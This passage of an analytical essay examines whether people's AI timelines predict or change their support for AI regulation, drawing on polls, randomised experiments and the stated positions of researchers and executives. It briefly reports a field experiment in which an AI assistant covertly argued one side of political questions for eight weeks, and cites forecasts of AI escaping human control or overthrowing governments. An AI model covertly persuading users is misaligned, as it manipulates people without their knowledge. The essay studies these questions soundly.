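The Sentience Institute reasons that if people expect these systems within five years, policymakers should expect greater public support for AI legislation. That would follow if the people who expect them soonest were the most supportive of legislation, but the averages can't show whether they are. For example, if 50 out of 100 people expect AGI within two years and 63 support a ban, all three columns below are possible.

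| | Strongest possible positive link | No link | Strongest possible negative link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a ban among the 50 who expect AGI within two years | 100% | 63% | 26% |
| Support for a ban among the other 50 | 26% | 63% | 100% |
| Correlation | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |

In the last column, most of the support comes from people who think AGI is further off, perhaps because those who expect it in two years have given up on stopping it. This explanation may be wrong, but the AIMS totals fit it as well as they fit the more familiar one.

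### What is known about individuals

The AIMS data could answer this question for 2023. The same 1,099 people answered both kinds of question, and Anthis and colleagues have published the data and code. A sample of that size can detect a correlation as small as about 0.06, which would explain less than half a percent of the variation in support. Their own models relate opinions to demographics and experience with AI, and experience, such as owning AI devices or following AI in the media, was the strongest predictor. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* reanalyses the same wave to measure how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowing or banning AI.

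Anyone who runs the missing comparison will have to decide how to handle extreme answers. Some respondents think that the technology already exists, others that it never will, and a few give dates centuries away. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public guessed the year by which the public as a whole would see a 50% chance that AI with subjective experience exists, and the standard deviation of their guesses was 433 years. With that much spread, a few very large answers can determine an ordinary correlation, so it would be better to rank the answers or group them into periods, with "never" as the last. The comparison should also control for age. In AIMS, 26% of people aged 18 to 35 thought some existing AIs were sentient, compared with 11% of those aged 55 or over, and views on policy may differ by age for unrelated reasons.

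The Swedish survey had no policy question, but it asked when people expected various effects of AI. People who expected mass unemployment early also tended to expect better living standards early (a correlation of 0.59). The expected dates for medical breakthroughs and for superintelligence beyond human control had a correlation of 0.42. These figures cover only people who thought both events in a pair would happen, and some of the correlation may come from respondents ticking the same box each time. Still, people with short timelines seem to expect the good and bad effects of AI to arrive together, which gives them reasons both to slow it and to speed it up.

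Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted the Swedish respondents into three groups by which effects they expected, ignoring when they expected them.

| Share expecting AI to lead to | Optimists (47%) | Ambivalents (42%) | Sceptics (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
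| Major deterioration of democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 11% | 65% | not reported |

Optimists and ambivalents both expect AI to bring large changes, but they would presumably disagree about whether to slow it. If so, it would be hard to predict people's policy views from whether they expect large changes soon without also knowing which changes they expect.

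The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, provides some indirect evidence. Unlike AIMS, it gave respondents a long description of each kind of AI. It defined "Expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents also said when they expected each. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

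The Future of Life Institute breaks these answers down by demographic group and by knowledge of AI, but not by expected date. For each group, it gives the share who think expert-level AI will be developed at all and the three approaches to development the group supports most. The table shows the comparisons in which a pause was among the top three for some groups but not others.

| Groups compared | Expect expert-level AI, where a pause is in the top three | Expect expert-level AI, where it is not |
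|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of what AI can do | Low 59% | Moderate 74%, high 86% |
| Self-rated knowledge of AI | None 65% | Basic 76%, working 78%, advanced or expert 71% |
| Household income | Under $50,000 67% | $50,000 to $100,000 76%, over $100,000 82% |
| Education | No degree 72% | Degree 80% |
| Sex | Women 74% | Men 76% |

In every row, a pause ranks higher among people who are less likely to expect expert-level AI. If expecting advanced AI were the main reason to want a pause, the pattern should be reversed. This evidence is weak, though, because respondents were asked whether the technology would arrive, not when, and because ranks don't measure the level of support. High scorers could support a pause more often than low scorers do and still prefer three other approaches.

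Other answers in the same survey fit the usual expectation. High scorers on the test were the most likely to think superhuman AI would be developed (77%, against 54% of low scorers) and to call possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it (79% against 48%). They also called most strongly for heavy regulation. The test measures something close to a timeline, since people lost points for thinking AI can't yet do things it already does, such as deceiving humans. So Americans who believe AI is far advanced may be more likely to want strict rules but not more likely to put a pause near the top of the list. Education and income could also explain both patterns.

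Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers about whether expert-level AI (73% and 72%) and superhuman AI (65% and 67%) would be developed. In a different poll a year later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Timelines can't explain this 22-point gap unless the parties' expectations diverged during that year, or the parties agree on whether advanced AI will come but not on when.

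In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the public agreed on average that governments should pass regulation now for AI with subjective experience (0.81, on a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement). They were neutral on average (0.01) about the statement that governments should regulate once such systems exist or will soon exist. Many people evidently didn't think rules should wait until the technology was near. AI researchers were close to neutral on both statements (−0.10 each). AI with subjective experience raises different worries from AGI, so these results may not apply to AGI.

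### Opinion in autumn 2026

The party figures on the pace of AI development come from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In late September 2026, 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

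Two other September polls asked about slowing or stopping AI development. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow it but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offered four positions on what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, more than twice the share who wanted development to stop.

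Pollsters have kept changing the question, so it is hard to tell whether these views have changed. The next table compares the AP-NORC and AIMS answers with results from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and a poll of registered voters in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*.

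| Poll | Question about | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, mid 2023 | Pace of AI development | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | Pace of AI development | 71% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |
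| Fox News, registered voters | Use of AI in the US | 60% | 30% | 6% | not reported |

The rise since 2023 is large enough that some of it is probably real. The later polls differ by about as much as one would expect from the change of wording alone, so their differences can't be used to tell whether opinion moved during 2026. The AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody was recorded as undecided. Its "too fast" figure is nearly the same as Pew's, but its other two are 8 and 6 points higher. That could mean that people who are unsure choose a milder answer when pollsters don't let them say so.

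Quinnipiac has asked several times, in the same form, whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll calls little changed. Opinion therefore grew more negative during a year of fast progress, then held steady for six months while progress continued. Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also reports that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Negative views also rose in a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, where nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, compared with 31% the year before, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively,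 poll finds*. These questions all concern attitudes to AI, and someone can grow more worried about it without wanting a different law.

In the AIMS survey, support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 57.7% in late 2021 to 61.5% in spring 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The rise was barely statistically significant on its own and narrowly missed significance after Anthis and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Meanwhile, people's forecasts of when sentient AI would arrive became significantly shorter, although the wording of that question had changed. A large shift in timelines alongside a small shift in policy views is what one would expect if the link between them were weak. The 2021 level of support was more surprising than the later rise, since forecasters' median prediction for it was 24.4%, less than half the actual figure.

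### How far the answers depend on the question

The reversed item in AIMS gives a rough estimate of people's tendency to agree with any statement. Although 71% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI, 37% agreed that they opposed it. These add up to 108%, so roughly 8% or more of the sample must have agreed with both. If this tendency adds the same number of points to each answer, and the true figures sum to 100%, then true support is 67%, still a majority, and true opposition is 33%.

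The framing of a question about a pause also made little difference. Anthis and colleagues reused a YouGov question that made the case for a six-month pause, and 69.1% of respondents supported a pause. When they presented the issue from the critics' side, 65.9% did.

The answers a poll offers matter much more. In AIMS, respondents could only agree or disagree with a ban on AGI smarter than humans, and 63% agreed. The Future of Life Institute also offered the option of developing superhuman AI only after someone confirms that it is safe and controllable. In that poll, 64% chose either this option or "never", but only 30% chose "never". When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as well as stopping, 30% again chose stopping. Many people who agree with a ban or a pause in a yes-or-no question would therefore probably choose something milder if it were offered. Some pollsters also pair each option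 with the strongest objection to it, as in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. This leaves little disagreement for beliefs about timelines to explain, as with the most popular rules among national security experts. Quinnipiac's four-way question divides people far more evenly, so asking it alongside a question about timelines would be more informative than another poll on whether AI needs rules.

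The samples also differ. AP-NORC interviews people from a panel recruited by random selection, and the Swedish researchers mailed a paper form to people who hadn't replied online. AIMS used commercial online panels, then weighted the results to match the census on characteristics such as age, income and education. Even after weighting, people who join online panels may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education. If panels miss people who hardly think about AI, they may also miss many who would have answered "never". That would narrow the range of timelines and make any correlation with policy views look smaller.

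The most serious problem is that many people don't seem to have a settled timeline. In the spring 2023 wave of AIMS, 24% said AI could never be sentient and 38% were unsure. When the same people had to say how many years away sentient AI was, without a "not sure" option, only 10% said never. So more than half of those who had ruled it out either gave a date or said it had already happened. Respondents' dates for AGI, which the survey left undefined, may be no firmer. If the reliability of such answers were 0.3, rather than the 0.5 assumed in the earlier example of measurement noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as about 0.18.

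## Does changing someone's timeline change the policies they support?

Randomised experiments can show whether timelines cause policy views, which surveys leave open. In the most direct test so far, telling Americans that AI would displace workers in 2026 rather than 2060 had no detectable effect on the policies they supported. But it also barely changed when they expected job losses, so the result doesn't show that timelines are unimportant.

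### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults for an article in *The Journal of Politics*. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival year for this "transformative AI" was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received no date.

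Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates, their worry about losing their jobs, and their support for several policies. Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which describes how distance in time affects people's judgement of risks. If a nearer danger feels more serious, the 2026 group should have been the most worried and the most supportive of government help.

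Shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss, or support for universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They also didn't meaningfully change when people expected job losses, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a UC Merced press release about the study. Only the 2060 text raised worry about job loss significantly above the control group's level. Menon and Zhang suggest people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The release also says shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with either the abstract or the 2060 result.

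When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that read a dated prediction, these readers were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies. Their added concern comes from reading that experts expect AI to replace workers, whatever the year, not from the timeline. Comparing the 2026 and 2060 groups, who read the same prediction with dates 34 years apart, shows the effect of the date itself.

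### What the null result rules out

A null result means that the data don't clearly distinguish an effect from zero. It can rule out large effects, but how large depends on the number of participants. Dividing 2,440 people equally gives 610 per group. The difference between two groups' average answers then has a standard error of √(1/610 + 1/610), or about 0.057 standard deviations, and a 95% margin of about ±0.11. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, this is between 5 and 6 percentage points. (In Field's reading experiment, with about 22 people per passage, the margin was about ±0.6 standard deviations.)

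So even if the 2026 and 2060 groups had supported a basic income equally, the earlier date could still have raised or lowered support by 5 points. An observed difference of 5 points would also have counted as a null result, and the true effect could then have been about 10 points. Based on this experiment, a short text about an early date for advanced AI is unlikely to change support for these policies by much more than 10 points.

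The effect of believing a date is a different quantity from the effect of reading one. To estimate it, researchers divide the text's effect on policy support by its effect on timelines:

effect of timeline on support = effect of text on support ÷ effect of text on timeline

The same division applies to the margin of error. The table shows how uncertainty grows when the text moves forecasts only slightly, assuming forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 years.

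| How far the text moves forecasts | In standard deviations | Margin on the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 | ±0.11 |
| 10 years | 0.5 | ±0.22 |
| 5 years | 0.25 | ±0.45 |
| 2 years | 0.1 | ±1.1 |

An effect of 1 would mean that support rises by one standard deviation when timelines shorten by one standard deviation, which is about as strong as the relationship can be. A margin of ±1.1 therefore rules out almost no possible effects.

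An experiment can fail to detect an effect of timelines even when they are a major cause of policy views. In the earlier example, timelines explained 44% of the variation in support for a pause, and support rose by about 0.67 standard deviations for each standard deviation of timeline. A text that moved forecasts by two years would raise support by only about 0.07 standard deviations. With 610 people per group, researchers would miss this effect about four times in five. To detect it 80% of the time, they would need about 3,500 people per group.

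Menon and Zhang's participants seem to have changed their timelines only a little. Those who read about the rapid development of generative AI predicted automation somewhat sooner, but the paper describes Americans' beliefs about automation risks as "stubborn". If participants had fully accepted the dates, the 2026 and 2060 groups' forecasts would have been 34 years apart. If they had shifted a tenth as much, the gap would have been 3.4 years, and the margin of error on the effect of timelines would have been about ±0.66.

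The division also assumes that the text affects policy views only by changing the expected date. The assumption is false when a dated group is compared with the control group, because the dated groups also read that AI could replace teachers and nurses. It is more plausible when the dated groups are compared with each other, but an early date might make the experts sound alarmist and reduce trust in the rest of the text.

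Sampling error is another reason not to read much into the 2060 result. Suppose, using invented figures, that worry rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the 2060 group and by 0.07 in each of the 2026 and 2030 groups. Only the first rise would be statistically significant, but the gap of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. These figures would also produce a significant rise when the three groups are combined, as Menon and Zhang found. The safer conclusion is that the 2026 text didn't worry people more than the 2060 text, rather than that distant dates are especially frightening.

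### Experiments about effects rather than dates

Other researchers have tried to change what people expect automation or AI to do, rather than when. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, gave workers research findings about automation and jobs. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had people use ChatGPT for work tasks. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, showed people a statement by a fictitious politician. The table compares these experiments with Menon and Zhang's.

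| Experiment | Participants | What varied between groups | Change in beliefs | Change in policy views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang, 2024 | 2,440 in the US | Date when AI displaces workers | Little change in expected dates | None detected |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2019 | 5,147 in the US and Germany | Information on automation's effects on jobs | Concern about unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations | None on average |
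| Haslberger and colleagues, 2023 | 1,041 in the UK | Use of ChatGPT | More positive about AI, no change in fear for own job | More support for training, less for limits on AI |
| Battiston and colleagues, 2024 | 11,418 in the US, Germany and Italy | Politician's view of AI's effects | More or less concern about job losses, depending on the statement | Demand for government action rose by 6.7 points or fell by 2.6 |

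Arntz and colleagues surveyed people aged 18 to 55 who had a job or were looking for one. One group read that digital technologies don't necessarily reduce employment, with evidence from a study of robots in 17 advanced economies. These readers became less concerned about rising unemployment, but on average their demand for redistribution, help for the poor and labour market programmes didn't change significantly. With about 1,300 people per group, the margin of error for each policy measure was about ±0.08 standard deviations. Dividing that by the 0.15 change in concern gives a margin of about ±0.5 for the effect of beliefs on policy views, so the study can't rule out a fairly strong effect.

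The average also combines opposite reactions. Before showing the text, Arntz and colleagues asked people whether technological progress would make human work more or less valuable. After reading it, the optimists, who expected work to become more valuable, wanted less government intervention. Those who expected no change wanted somewhat more, and the pessimists' policy views stayed the same. Yet concern about unemployment fell among the pessimists and the neutral group, but not among the optimists. If that concern drove demand for government intervention, the pessimists should have changed their policy views and the optimists should not have.

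Arntz and colleagues suggest two opposing effects. People who worry less may see less need for help, but people who had thought the problem too large for any government to handle may become more willing to support policies once it looks manageable. In the simple decision model, reading the text lowers the expected loss but raises the share of that loss a policy can avert. A message about timelines could have the same mixed effect.

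Zhang had already found that people can change their beliefs without changing their policy views. In three experiments in Zhang's *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019), raising awareness of workplace automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. Haslberger and colleagues, reviewing Zhang's work, note that the information did change people's factual beliefs about the risks. This is stronger evidence than a null result from a text that people may not have believed, but the beliefs were about the risk of automation rather than its date.

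Battiston and colleagues did change participants' policy views. In October and November 2024, they randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, or no statement. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly to continue. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The largest of these effects is about 0.14 standard deviations, which an experiment with 610 people per group would fail to detect about one time in three.

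However, the pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers, and the optimistic one promised to promote AI. People may have been responding to the proposal as much as to the forecast, so the 6.7 points can't be treated as the effect of expecting job losses. Support for individual policies didn't closely follow the forecasts either. All three statements raised support for redistribution and for education policies by similar amounts, although one included a forecast that AI would create jobs. Support for a tax on robots varied more, and was significantly higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

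Prior beliefs mattered here too, but in a different way. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement mostly raised concern about job losses among people who were initially optimistic. A message seems to have more effect when it contradicts what someone already thinks, provided they take it seriously. The effects didn't last. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed on whether politicians should intervene or on any specific policy.

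Haslberger and colleagues gave people experience with AI instead of information about it. In July 2023, they asked 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were and answer questions about a complex document. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Those who used it were no more afraid of losing their own jobs. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses.

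They were also clearly more supportive of government training programmes, and slightly more supportive of job guarantees and unemployment benefits. Haslberger and colleagues' explanation is that people who expected to gain from AI thought that others would lose through no fault of their own. The published version of the study, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), focuses on the support for training and similar policies that help people adapt. The effects differed by sex. Men who used ChatGPT became more supportive of training, while women's views on it stayed the same. Men's support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and women's fell by about the same amount.

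This was how early users reacted to an early system. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports the researchers' caution that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more capable and companies use it more widely. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that workers who use AI for more hours a week are more afraid of losing their jobs to it, and that this fear is concentrated among people who use it for core tasks such as programming. Half an hour with ChatGPT in 2023 may have been too little to produce that fear. But the finding by Hartley and colleagues is a correlation, so it may also reflect people in exposed jobs using AI more.

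### Why policy views barely moved

One reason may be that people don't believe the dates. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 was more credible than 2026, and the small change in expected dates also fits this explanation. Most people in the Swedish survey thought that machines will never do all jobs as well as humans, and someone who thinks so would have little reason to accept that widespread job displacement was about two years away. By contrast, 87% of the people who rated Arntz and colleagues' information found it trustworthy. It described what had already happened and cited a published study, whereas nobody can check a forecast in advance.

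A forecast can also fail to change policy views because people already expect it. Americans who already expected AGI within about two years, as was typical in the 2023 AIMS survey, might have learned nothing from the 2026 text, while those who expected it much later would have learned the most but had the most reason to reject it. Arntz and colleagues ran into the familiarity problem with a second text, which said that automation had helped skilled workers at the expense of less skilled ones. It had little effect, probably because almost 90% of people already thought that automation would affect social groups unequally. To separate disbelief from familiarity in an experiment on dates, researchers would need to ask for people's forecasts before showing them the text, and ask afterwards whether they found it credible.

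Neither explanation accounts for Zhang's earlier experiments or for the pessimists in Arntz and colleagues' study, because those people did change their beliefs. Their policy opinions may already have been settled. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI assistant argued for one side of political questions, including universal basic income. If eight weeks of persuasion aimed at political views has little effect, a single text on a subject only indirectly related to basic income is unlikely to have a larger one.

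People can have settled policy opinions even if their timelines are as unsettled as those in the AIMS survey. Someone who has hardly thought about when advanced AI will arrive is unlikely to have based an opinion about basic income on it, so they might easily change their timeline and keep their opinion. The fading of the effects that Battiston and colleagues found fits this explanation, but other events in those two months, including a US presidential election and the collapse of the German government, may have outweighed the original message.

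People may also support these policies for reasons unrelated to AI. Retraining and unemployment insurance help people who lose their jobs for any reason, and supporters of a basic income may want it mainly to reduce poverty. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, retraining was already so popular with the public that there were few people left to persuade. Basic income is a better test because it divided the public much more evenly. Beliefs about who gains and loses from AI could also matter more than beliefs about when it will arrive.

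Finally, opposite reactions may have cancelled out, since a near date can make retraining look more urgent to some people and hopeless to others. If equal numbers reacted each way, average support wouldn't change, and comparing randomly assigned groups shows only the average effect. But Menon and Zhang also found no effect on support for basic income, which doesn't depend on there being new jobs to move into. That makes cancellation less convincing as the whole explanation.

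### Jobs rather than safety

These experiments mostly concern the effects of AI on work. Menon and Zhang asked about basic income, limits on automation, retraining and funding for AI research. Battiston and colleagues asked about nine policies, including minimum wages, tax credits for innovation and stronger regulation of AI and social media. None of the experiments measured support for a pause, a ban on superintelligence or compulsory safety tests before release. Menon and Zhang's texts gave a date for job losses, which may matter less to people's views on safety rules than a date for AI that could escape human control.

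Information about AI seems to affect support for restrictions more than support for welfare policies. Haslberger and colleagues describe an experiment by Gallego and colleagues in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating workers. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of language models doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. In the UK experiment, however, people who had used ChatGPT became less supportive of limits on AI.

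All three experiments changed people's impressions of AI's capabilities or risks without giving a date. Seeing a machine do their job may shorten people's timelines, but it also makes the threat more concrete and personal. Menon and Zhang did vary the date, and found no increase in support for limiting automation. Together, these results suggest that support for restrictions depends more on what people think AI can do to them than on when they expect it to happen. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments differed in country, wording and type of technology.

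Newer projects won't settle the question because they don't vary the timeline people are given. In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment with 1,500 planned participants. Each would watch a video about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economic idea. The outcomes include an index of support for AI-specific regulation, but the registry entry lists no results. Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes a study with 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany. It compares experts' predictions about AI's economic consequences with a simulated encounter with AI as a coworker or competitor, and the messages vary in whether the news is good or bad.

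To test whether timelines affect support for a pause, researchers would have to give people different dates for AGI, check that their forecasts changed, and then ask about a pause. Even with a persuasive text, they would need a large sample. If the text moved forecasts by a quarter of a standard deviation, and each standard deviation changed support by 0.2 standard deviations, support in the two groups would differ by only 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 6,300 people per group, more than twice as many as in Battiston and colleagues' smallest group.

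Asking about the policy both before and after the text would considerably reduce the number of people needed, because it removes much of the variation between people that is unrelated to the experiment. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 2,300 people per group would be enough. In the persuasion experiment, participants answered the same three questions about basic income immediately before and after talking to a chatbot.

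## Do advocates, legislative witnesses and officials divide by timeline?

Public figures in the AI debate don't divide neatly by timeline. They state their forecasts and policy demands publicly, so anyone can compare the two person by person. Some supporters and some opponents of strict limits expect AI to surpass human experts within a few years, while others on each side think that is much further away. Several have also changed their position, and their policy views did not always follow their timelines.

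### Four combinations of date and policy

In the grid below, a short timeline means expecting AI to match or surpass human experts within about five years. A restrictive policy would license, slow or halt development of the most advanced systems.

Daniel Kokotajlo combines a short timeline with a restrictive policy. In the late November podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected people to lose control to AI systems within a couple of years unless someone substantially slowed the AI companies. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a former leader of alignment work at OpenAI, is less certain about the date. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government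 would exist within a year. He considered that chance high enough to argue that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets.

In 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected AGI soon and favored permissive policy. In January he said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In May he told the Senate Commerce Committee that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has expressed similar views. In March 2024 he guessed that AI would do well on any test people could give it within five years, and in September 2026 he dismissed AI risks as overblown, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

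Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, had a long timeline and wanted strict rules. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May 2023, he told senators that AGI wasn't close, despite what the media suggested, and mentioned 50 years as a possibility. He wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines, and an agency to monitor systems afterwards. Many of his worries, such as misinformation, concerned systems that people were already using.

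Yann LeCun, who compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines before they were invented, had a long timeline and favored permissive policy. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, held a similar position, at least on a pause. Erdil debated Kokotajlo in the November episode. He gave a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, had a median of 2040 for full automation, and thought it was too early to pause.

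| | Wants development licensed, slowed or halted | Opposes a slowdown or strict licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | Kokotajlo (2026), Christiano (2026) | Altman (2025), Huang (2024 and 2026) |
| Long timeline | Marcus (2023) | LeCun (2023), Erdil (2026) |

The grid shows that all four combinations exist, but not how common each one is. People who think AI is distant and not very important have little reason to testify or go on podcasts about it, so the bottom row is probably underrepresented in public debate.

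Kokotajlo and Erdil fit the usual expectation, because Kokotajlo has the earlier date and wants the stricter policy. They disagree about dates mostly because Kokotajlo thinks AI systems will learn to use AI companies' limited chips and data so much more efficiently that each generation speeds up the next many times over. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is too weak. Yet Patel, who hosted the debate, reports that the two didn't consider a 20% chance and a chance above 50% to be hugely different, and agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case. They also disagreed about whether AIs far more capable than humans would treat people well, and about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Their dispute over a pause may therefore be as much about how dangerous advanced AI would be as about when it will arrive.

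### Positions outside the grid

Some people would favor the same policies under almost any timeline. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They want an aggressive policy response because they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Their policy depends on what researchers understand when they build superintelligence, rather than on when it arrives. In the decision model described earlier, their L is so large that even a small P is enough to justify the policy.

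Long timelines don't always reassure people either. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is many technical innovations away, if it is possible at all, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough to reach it. But he also thinks pursuing it can do damage, as the title *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) indicates.

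In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan sort people by two questions other than timelines. The first is whether they take seriously AI's potential to transform society. The second is whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the pace at which organisations change. Many AI company leaders take only the potential seriously, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same group, since these critics accept the same picture of superintelligence and therefore concentrate on slowing the growth of AI's capabilities.

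People in the opposite corner take only the obstacles seriously. They treat existing institutions as fixed and often work on limiting how organisations use AI. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI as examples. Restrictive policies therefore appear in both corners of their chart, for different reasons. As with Pew's question about regulation, a survey could count both groups as supporters of strict rules.

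Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect society to change at the speed of people and organisations. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal". On policy, Kapoor and colleagues want reformed institutions and a society that can withstand harm from AI, with alignment as only one of several defences. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Their timelines are fairly short for capabilities and long for effects on society, and the timeline for society seems to matter more to their policy preferences.

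Kapoor and colleagues also doubt one of the main reasons for very short timelines. They distinguish open-ended tasks from tasks whose results are easy to check, on which AI has improved rapidly. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test with better models. If the results change their forecast, it would be possible to see whether their preference for resilience changes too.

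### People who changed their position

Following one person whose forecast changes is a better test than comparing two people with different forecasts, because much else about the person stays the same. Altman has the longest public record. At the May 2023 hearing with Marcus, he proposed safety standards, independent audits and an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for AI projects above a certain level of capability. The following week he and two colleagues wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. Marcus thought AGI was much further away, but he asked the same senators for fairly similar measures.

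By early 2025 Altman's timeline had shortened to within about four years, but he favored looser regulation than before. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that May, he agreed that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to help develop standards. The other three said yes, but Altman said he didn't think it was needed, though it could be helpful (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders.

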